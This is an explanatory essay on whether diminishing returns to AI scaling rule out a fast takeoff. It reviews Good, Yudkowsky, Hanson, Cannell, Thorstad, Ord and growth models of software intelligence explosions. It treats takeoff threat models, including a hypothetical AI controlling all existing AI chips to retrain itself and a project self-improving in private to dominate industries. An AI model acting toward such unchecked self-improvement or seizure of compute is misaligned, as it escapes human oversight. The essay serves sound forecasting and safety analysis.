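# Diminishing returns to AI scaling, and whether a near-human-level AI could fall far short of humanity as a whole

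## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computation. Much of the field's progress over the past decade has come from it. Returns to scaling diminish if each increase in size and computation adds less ability than the one before. One argument is that, because of diminishing returns, the first AI systems with general abilities will be at or below roughly the level of a single person. They would then fall far short of humanity as a whole, meaning what many people achieve together through division of labour, tools and stored knowledge. The argument, if correct, is a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond humanity as a whole within days to months.

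In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Each increase in a model's size and computation brings a smaller gain in ability.
2. The first general systems therefore stay at or below the level of one person.
3. A system at that level adds little to what humanity as a whole can already do.
4. So no fast takeoff follows.

Any of these can fail on its own. Gains can shrink for a long time before they stop, and AI may still pass the human level as its progress slows. A system no better than one person can still add a great deal if its owners run a million copies. AI that adds little to human effort in general could add a lot to AI research, which employs a tiny fraction of humanity and is where a takeoff would have to begin.

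If a step in the argument fails, that doesn't prove the opposite conclusion either. AI could overtake every person, and later every organisation, over thirty years without a fast takeoff.

### What goes into a model

The systems discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to set the parameters, and inference compute is the number used to run the trained model on a task. One can partly substitute for the other. A model that reasons at length before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems that it fails on a quick first try. Falling returns to training compute therefore do not show how much a model would improve with more inference compute.

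Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the compute needed to match the results of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may come after human-level AI (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. They stress that each factor is uncertain, which makes the product even more uncertain.

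Even if AI's abilities stop improving, efficiency gains would let the same budget buy more AI work. Genewein and colleagues make a more cautious assumption, that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. They calculate that a job costing $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years.

### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

People use "diminishing returns" to mean at least four different things, and the argument above is much stronger for some of these meanings than for others. An imaginary test with no maximum score can illustrate the differences. Suppose a model scores 40 points on it after training with one unit of compute.

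On the mildest reading, diminishing returns means that each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. Suppose the score rises by 10 points whenever compute doubles. Going from one unit to two adds 10 points, going from two to three adds about 6, and going from 100 to 101 adds about a seventh of a point. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, which is about 3.3 doublings, the score still climbs by a steady 33 points a year, though each year's gain takes ten times as much added compute as the last.

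A stronger claim is that the gain per doubling also shrinks. For example, the first doubling might add 10 points, the second 5, the third 3.3, the fourth 2.5, and so on. The first ten doublings, about three years of growth at the same tenfold pace, would then add 29 points and the next ten fewer than 7, so exponential growth in compute would no longer produce steady progress. The score would still have no upper limit, because enough doublings would bring it to any total, but nobody could pay for the doublings needed to reach very high scores.

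Forecasters often use "diminishing returns" to mean a result worse than a scaling law predicted. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data and training compute. If the curve for our test implied 80 points for the next model and the model scores 76, returns have fallen short of the forecast, even if 76 is a large improvement on the last model. Gains can also shrink without falling short, if the curve predicted that they would shrink. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on Gwern.net, treats the shortfall as the phrase's real meaning. That usage is sensible for tracking whether a method still works, but it is a poor guide to the distance from human level, since a model can miss its forecast and still beat everybody.

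Last, the score may have a ceiling. If successive doublings add 20 points, then 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, a score that starts at 40 approaches 80 but never passes it. If a typical person scores 65, the model overtakes that person at the second doubling, but if the person scores 90, it never catches up. The height of the ceiling therefore matters far more than its existence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes the similar point that when a growth curve levels off, the plateau may lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

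The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility of such a ceiling in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He allowed that machines might prove useful for storing and retrieving information but uninspired at everything else, though he thought it "odds on" that there is no such ceiling. In a note he wondered whether a brain, natural or artificial, might become too big to organise, as companies and countries can. He was more convinced by mundane explanations for the limits of human brains, such as that a larger head would make people top-heavy. Genewein and colleagues also consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. They describe one way it could happen, the abstraction barrier, in which systems that learn from human concepts prove unable to form new ones from raw data.

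Diminishing returns would keep AI systems at or below the level of one person only if capability had a ceiling in that range, or if the gain from each doubling of input shrank fast enough for progress to stall there. A smaller gain from each additional unit of input would not be enough.

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of input, because the same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 2% of the steps in a task and its successor on 1%. The gain is a single percentage point, which looks like a small return on a large training bill. But if a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the older model finishes 13% of the time and the newer one 37%, nearly three times as often, assuming mistakes are independent.

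### One person, and tens of thousands of experts

"Human level" also needs a standard of comparison, which is one person in the argument's second step and humanity in its third. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that, in virtually all fields, reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The system should also be about ten times faster. The hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited time and tools, people could win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

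The two bars are far apart. Ten thousand experts, the bottom of that range, put in 100,000 years of work over a decade, and the AI would have to beat the result in about one year. The count of years overstates what the group achieves, since large teams duplicate effort and wait for one another. But it also understates the gap by treating a year of an expert's work as equal to a year of a median person's. Genewein and colleagues note that a system that performed at expert level in every field, and no higher, would fall between the two definitions. Even their higher bar is well short of humanity as a whole, because it compares the AI with a group the size of a large company or a specialised research field working on one problem at a time, while humanity has billions of people working on many problems at once.

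Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI differently, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. This definition requires more skill than the median-person standard but leaves out physical tasks. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. By the median-person standard, the same model might be closer to AGI or further from it, depending on which tasks one counts.

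Researchers have at least proposed a detailed way to measure progress toward the lower bar. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. Falling below the median on even one faculty would probably mean that the system struggles with some real work. Burnell and colleagues add that good tests do not yet exist for several of the ten, including attention, learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

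Profiles of this kind are necessary because current models are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports scores at or above the 98th percentile of adults in verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st in perceptual reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the everyday work of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their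 successors did not meet the standard for an employee either. Some low scores are partly an effect of the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on the puzzle games when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such abilities "jagged" and hard to assess with a single metric. Whether AI is below human level therefore has to be asked separately for each ability. It also follows that the first system to reach the human median on every ability will be far above it on many, because its weakest ability will be the last to reach the median.

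AI ability can also be measured by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the testing organisation METR updates as new models appear, compares AI agents with skilled professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. On tasks where agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy, so a two-hour horizon on these tasks doesn't imply that the agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. The professionals also start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire, and someone who already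 knew it would often need less time.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. A single member of DeepMind's hypothetical expert group would work about 20,000 hours in ten years. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR counts only work that people cannot split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule is useful for comparing AI with one person, but it leaves out much of what large groups are good at when AI is compared with them.

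### Recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is when AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the classic statement of the idea, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

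Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" in a deliberately broad sense. It covers research done almost entirely by people as well as research done entirely by AI, and outcomes ranging from an explosion of ability to gains that soon fizzle out. AI that writes part of its successor's code already counts, but that is little evidence about whether a fast takeoff is coming. A fast takeoff depends on another kind of return, in which the input is AI's own ability and the output is the pace of AI progress. If doubling the ability more than doubles the pace, growth accelerates faster than any exponential until something limits it. If doubling the ability less than doubles the pace, progress still speeds up in absolute terms as long as extra ability helps at all, but more slowly than an exponential would.

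Good compared his machine with any one man, however clever, but frontier AI models are built by large organisations. A machine could outdo each engineer in such an organisation and still design worse machines than all of them together. Good partly answered this in his earlier essay, where he expected machines to communicate so much faster than a human committee that they could act as a single machine. Whether AI systems do combine that smoothly is an empirical question, which nobody could test in 1965 because there were no such systems.

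Good also expected returns on spending to grow rather than shrink. He wrote that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical to build, but that if engineers could build one, doubling the spending would probably produce an ultraintelligent machine. In his 1962 essay, he similarly wrote that going from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, while going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He did not derive either figure. He guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978.

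## Arguments from first principles: does each gain in intelligence make the next one easier?

Good argued that a clever enough machine could design a better one. He left open how much better it would be, and how much work the one after that would take. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), treats this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Developers, or an AI itself, put computing power and better algorithms into a system and get cognitive labour out. They use that labour to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, which supply more labour for the next round. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much cognitive labour each round yields for what was put in.

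### The threshold for a chain reaction

Yudkowsky starts from a simpler process, the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which physicists set off in a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron leads to an average of k new ones. A burst of neutrons dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one. The same arithmetic applies to improvements in AI. Suppose developers make one improvement, and each improvement makes k more of the same size possible. If k is 0.5, the total comes to two improvements, and if k is 0.9, it comes to ten. If k is one or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the process stops it.

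A fast takeoff requires short rounds as well as a return above one. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, but its neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, a gain that has to wait for a new chip factory is like the late neutrons, and a software change that takes effect at once is like the prompt ones.

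If k is below one, the result is what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. The argument for it is that, on most problems, exponentially more computing yields only a linear improvement. Suppose a system that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back the base-10 logarithm of w. A million units then return 6, and putting those 6 back in raises the return to about 6.000003. In such a world engineers could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only logarithmically more than one, and it would be cheaper to employ people. Of Yudkowsky's scenarios, this is the closest to the argument that general AI will fall far short of humanity as a whole. But it is hard to see why the law would hold only for machines, and if it also held for people, the millions of researchers now at work would achieve little more than one university department.

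If k is slightly above one, AI adds to economic growth gradually, and no single system contributes more than a tiny share of progress in computer science. Yudkowsky expects k to be far above one, because an AI could do the equivalent of enlarging its brain or speeding up its neurons, which people have never been able to do with the proceeds of farming, science or computing. He also draws on the history of chess programs and human evolution.

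He did not estimate k, and he conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. He also left open how steep the curve of self-improvement is near human level. AI might be improving rapidly when it reaches that level, or it might have already used up the easy gains. He was nearly as uncertain about how able an AI has to be for the process to start. He guessed somewhere between an improved compiler (a program that translates and speeds up other programs) and a fast von Neumann working on many things in parallel.

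### Many small innovations

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve one another, in private, until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

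Hanson has kept to this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects intelligence to be more like organisms and industry, which progress through many little things, than like academic theories with a simple core. In a passage that appears in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he objects that a sudden takeoff would require innovation to be far lumpier than it has been so far.

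Yudkowsky answered in the debate that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up their own improvement. A mouse helps a programmer but does not make the programmer cleverer. Hanson's point counts against a lone AI that finds one brilliant trick, but less against a company that runs a great many AI researchers, since together they could produce many small insights.

Hanson also expected fast growth. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson looked at the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that the next such transition would bring an economic doubling time of a week to a month. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the gains or the whole economy would share them, so Hanson's position gives little support to the view that AI will stay near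 the level of one person.

They also disagreed about method. Hanson trusted comparisons with past cases and distrusted new concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that past trends all came from researchers with human brains, and might not hold once the researchers changed. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd if such a mind still took 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. He added that everyone who reasons from past cases seems to pick a different set. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil with the growth of computing power, and one online critic with failed prophecies of a new world. The objection is fair, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much each gain in intelligence would help produce the next.

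### If intelligence is hard

The sceptical side of this dispute was stated more explicitly in online discussions in 2022, as the hard intelligence hypothesis. It holds that the resources used to raise intelligence have sublinear returns, meaning that twice the resources bring less than twice the return. Intelligence is itself one of those resources, because a capable AI can do the design work.

The argument starts with an AI that is just able to design a successor and assigns it a score of 100 points. That AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and so on. The scale is additive, so a ten-point gap represents the same amount of intelligence anywhere on it. According to the argument, a fast takeoff requires either the time between generations to shorten or the gap in points to widen. If intelligence is hard, the time lengthens and the gap narrows. The step from the third generation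 to the fourth might take one month and add 50 points, while the step from the seventh to the eighth takes six months and adds 20. The process still produces vastly superhuman AI, but only after a long time, and going from human to superhuman level takes longer than the last stage of reaching human level did. So the hypothesis, even if true, gives no reason to think that AI will stop at the level of one person.

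Two of the steps are weaker than they look. First, shorter waits are not enough for a fast takeoff, since they could shrink from twelve months to eleven and never fall below ten. Second, the gaps between scores can widen even when returns are sublinear. Suppose each AI can improve on itself by the square root of its score, which is sublinear. Starting from 100, the scores then run 100, 110, 120.5, 131.5, and each gap is slightly wider than the one before. The gaps narrow only if a smarter designer adds fewer points than a less capable one did with the same effort, which requires the problem to get harder faster than the designers get better.

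The hypothesis rests on that premise, which its proponent called a strong intuition and admitted being unable to prove. Others had the opposite intuition. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they spend much of their effort coordinating with one another, so an AI with human talents and none of these handicaps might already be far ahead. Another reply was that the range of human intelligence is narrow, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so returns near the human level should be roughly constant, though they could still be very small.

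Another objection to runaway improvement is that an AI that judges its successors by its own beliefs could pass on its mistakes. For example, an AI convinced that the earth is flat would reject better-informed candidates. Defenders of a fast takeoff answered that projects with such flaws would lose to projects without them. That may be true, but a fast takeoff would leave little time for such competition.

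### The choice of scale

The larger difficulty is that nobody has an additive scale of intelligence. The table scores an imaginary chain of five AIs on two scales. Every ten-point rise on the first scale corresponds to a doubling on the second, so both rank the AIs in the same order.

| Generation | First scale | Gain | Second scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 32 | 31 |
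| 2 | 190 | 40 | 512 | 480 |
| 3 | 220 | 30 | 4,096 | 3,584 |
| 4 | 240 | 20 | 16,384 | 12,288 |

On the first scale intelligence looks hard, and on the second it looks like the start of an explosion. The machines are the same.

Real measures have this problem too. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of skill at chess, are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so those odds have grown exponentially, and he sees no agreement about which description is more natural. Reliability is similar. In the earlier example of the 100-step job, raising accuracy by one percentage point per step nearly tripled the success rate.

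Some facts about AI progress don't depend on how we measure ability. If each generation takes longer to build than the last, that remains true on any scale. Ord also shows that if ability on one measure would grow without limit by some definite date, it would do so on any other measure, as long as neither can level off while the other keeps rising. That condition can fail in ordinary cases. When a system stops making mistakes, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its score on a percentage test only reaches 100.

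It is safer to use quantities that have their own units than points of intelligence. Examples are the months needed to build the next system and the number of people needed to match what it does. The comparison between AI and humanity is also about that number of people.

### From one person to a civilisation within days

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff), the engineer Jacob Cannell considers whether an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within hours or days. He thinks this is possible but unlikely. The AI would need orders of magnitude more computing power, better hardware or better software, and he looks for limits on each.

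Cannell's argument about software rests on the idea of a Pareto frontier, the point at which engineers can improve one quality of a design only by giving up some of another. Engineers in a new field start far from the frontier and approach it as the field matures. Video-game programmers, for example, soon reached the limits of each new generation of hardware, and better programming could not make a modern game run on a 1970s console. Cannell believes that neural networks are already a mature solution, because evolution and human researchers arrived at them separately. He therefore thinks a sudden software gain of several orders of magnitude is unlikely. This is the weakest part of his argument, because it is a judgement about designs that nobody has found yet.

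The hardware argument is more definite. New chips take months or years to arrive, so an AI trying to improve itself quickly would have to use existing ones. Cannell assumed that each round of self-improvement requires training a new model. He wrote when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. He also estimated that training a human-level AI would take between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and assumed that each further level would take ten times more. At the upper estimate, the first level above human would take about ten days even if the AI controlled all of those chips. At the lower estimate, it might advance three levels in a week. If training did not work well across scattered sites, each round would take 10 to 100 times longer.

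These figures make an overnight jump look implausible, but they are much weaker evidence against a takeoff that lasts months. If the first level takes ten days and the second takes a hundred, an AI with all the chips would be two levels up in under four months. AI companies have also bought far more chips since then, which shortens each round. Cannell replies that every year of ordinary progress also makes the rest of civilisation, with its own AI, harder to overtake. Some improvements need no new training run. Ord mentions changes to the software around a model, which can take seconds, but he expects these to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

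### The philosophical case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One reason is that he thinks a claim this large needs extraordinary evidence. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it grows that much in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

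He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest does not change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chips are also approaching physical limits of heat and size. Ability seems to lag behind computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

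Chips, however, kept improving exponentially through that fall in productivity, because companies added labour and capital faster than the problem got harder. AI that can do research would add to the labour, and several of Thorstad's online critics made this their main reply. Diminishing returns slow growth only if they outpace the growth in effort, so the question is again how large they are. The bottleneck argument also leaves room for a lot of change. As Ord notes, AI research that ran ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year.

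Whether the evidence shows diminishing returns in ability depends on the scale used to measure it. Thorstad cites work in which exponentially more computing produced only linear gains in chess ratings and other measures, but a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. He challenges his opponents to name a measure on which AI improves exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now an obvious candidate. He could fairly respond by asking whether a longer time horizon means a proportional gain in the ability to design better AI, which redefining intelligence can't settle.

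Thorstad's case is stronger when he examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a small difference in ability determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

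*Rebooting the Singularity*, a published reply by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, concedes some of this. It separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. It also defends the strong version with data and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position, judging the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but treating rapid changes that matter for safety as credible.

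A reader of *Rebooting the Singularity* questioned its assumption that twice the computing power gives twice the researchers, since copies of one AI all have the same training and ideas. The co-author replied that copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, could retrain and take up different problems, whereas a company that hires ever more people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few extra Avas would count almost fully as extra researchers, but expected a company of only Avas to share all her blind spots. Both points are plausible, and how much each one matters depends on how many copies there are and how differently they can be made to think.

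### What reasoning alone can settle

Arguments like these can show that a chain of AIs designing their successors doesn't have to end in either a fast takeoff or a fizzle. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how large the returns are and how long each round takes, and those numbers can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

Yudkowsky hoped to narrow the disagreement by making the rival positions precise. He proposed that researchers write each position as a set of growth curves, state which historical facts would refute it, combine the curves in a common model, and weigh them by how well they fit the past. He posed this as an open problem and did not do the work himself. He expected even a finished model to give only a handful of crude yes-or-no answers.

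Measurement may not settle the question near the threshold either. If each improvement leads to 0.99 more, the total approaches a hundred times the first improvement, while at 1.01 it grows without limit. Yet ten rounds after the first improvement, the two processes are yielding 0.90 and 1.10 improvements per round. Ord considers measures of AI ability too rough to show which side of the threshold a process is on. He adds that returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes the shape of the whole curve. He would still count returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion and returns below it as evidence against.

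## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Much of the modelling that Yudkowsky called for has since come from economics, which had an equation for the output of research long before anyone applied it to AI. Charles Jones published the standard version in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

dA/dt = δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.

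The duplication exponent, λ, describes how much progress increases when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating.

The idea-difficulty exponent, β, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of technology, δR<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>−β</sup>, so each doubling of technology divides that rate by 2<sup>β</sup>. If β is 0.75, a team that now improves its technology by 10% a year will manage only about 6% a year once the technology has doubled.

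A fixed number of researchers therefore produces ever slower percentage growth. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributed to better technology supporting a larger population, which in turn supplied more researchers. AI could drive a similar feedback loop much faster, because more copies of a more efficient AI can run on the same chips.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

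Ord sets out how recent work adapts the equation. Let A stand for the efficiency of an AI that does research as well as a person, so that doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If AI does all the research, then research effort is R = CA, where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

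The growth rate is now δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>. If compute is fixed, only the last factor changes over time, so the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. This is because each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, but also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>.

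If AI-driven software progress keeps accelerating while physical compute and human staff stay fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes this as the classic scenario of its three. It also matters most for a fast takeoff, because it doesn't require new chips.

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and that λ is 0.6. Each later doubling then takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before if β is 0.75, and about 0.90 times as long if β is 0.45.

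| β | Length of tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 15 months | 8.3 years | 32 years |
| 0.60 | 6 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.45 | 2.4 months | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings fits into roughly five years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at the end of that period, called a vertical asymptote.

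None of these rows shows a fast takeoff. Even in the accelerating case, a thousandfold gain takes more than three years, and a doubling takes less than a month only after efficiency has risen about 260,000-fold. But if the first doubling took one month instead of six, everything in the table would happen in a sixth of the time. The whole accelerating case would take ten months, and even the decelerating case would bring a thousandfold gain in about 17 months. Over the first few doublings, the initial speed matters more than whether λ exceeds β.

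The derivation also assumes that AI already does all the research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) instead model research labour as the sum of human researchers and the AI workforce. If the human staff is fixed, doubling efficiency doubles only the AI part, so growth accelerates only once AI's share of research labour exceeds β/λ. With β at 0.45 and λ at 0.6, that threshold is three-quarters. If an AI company's staff and compute stopped growing when AI did half its research, its progress could therefore slow while the company was still on the way to an intelligence explosion.

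### Reading the returns from history

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the gain from extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio is therefore the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort.

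When the ratio is above one, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, that gain is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. The ratio works much like Yudkowsky's k, except that it counts doublings rather than single improvements.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson base their case for an explosion on this ratio. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, so that every gain in efficiency adds to the research workforce. To estimate whether these gains would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, they compare how quickly efficiency has doubled in several areas of AI with how quickly research inputs have grown. Their estimates of the ratio run from 1 to 4. Progress would continue at a constant exponential rate if the ratio were 1 and accelerate if it were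 higher.

Other researchers have made similar estimates, but their results vary more. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision data to estimate the ratio at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill (2025) found 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found 0.83 for computer chess. Three of these four central estimates are above one, but only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above one, from 1.07 to 3.21.

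All of these figures come from a period when companies were also buying far more compute. If part of the progress came from the larger experiments this compute allowed, counting only researchers as the input overstates their productivity. An explosion at fixed compute would not benefit from such growth in compute.

The letter r means different things in these papers. Eth and Davidson use it for the ratio λ/β, Ord uses it for the power to which A is raised (1 + λ − β), and Whitfill and Wu use it for the price of compute. The first two definitions are easy to confuse because on both of them progress accelerates when r is above 1. The accelerating case in the table has an r of 1.33 on Eth and Davidson's definition and 1.15 on Ord's. An r of 2 is well within Eth and Davidson's range, but on Ord's definition it is impossible if λ is at most 1 and ideas get even slightly harder to find.

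### More labour, or more intelligence?

Ord points out that these models describe growth in the amount of AI labour, because A measures efficiency. He suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name than "intelligence explosion". The number of copies could grow from a thousand to a million while each remained exactly as able as one human researcher. The models are therefore relevant to comparing AI with many people working together, and they are compatible with the view that no single system ever outperforms one person.

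He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more useful. But he also suggests that AI might remain worse than people at some tasks even with unlimited efficiency. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer can check. On problems without such a check, performance may level off however much compute is available. A labour explosion could then produce enormous amounts of mathematics and code without producing equally good judgement about, for example, which research questions are worth asking.

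### The time it takes to go round the loop

In the accelerating case of the worked example, efficiency becomes infinite after about five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The date shows only that the equation must stop fitting reality before then. His main mathematical result is that growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

One example is dA/dt = A log(A). The growth rate of A keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Its number of digits grows exponentially. This could happen if AI researchers learned a little from one another's work, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. Few smooth equations behave this way, and a small amount of duplicated effort would reduce this to a slower kind of growth.

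They become much more common once the model includes the time each improvement takes. In a smooth equation, every tiny gain immediately contributes to the next. In practice, a person or an AI has to design a change, test it, perhaps train a new model, and put that model to work. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too near a speaker. The volume rises in steps because each louder sound has to cross the room before the microphone picks it up. At 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second.

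Whether A grows continuously or in steps makes a large difference. Under the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains instead arrive in yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is very fast, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

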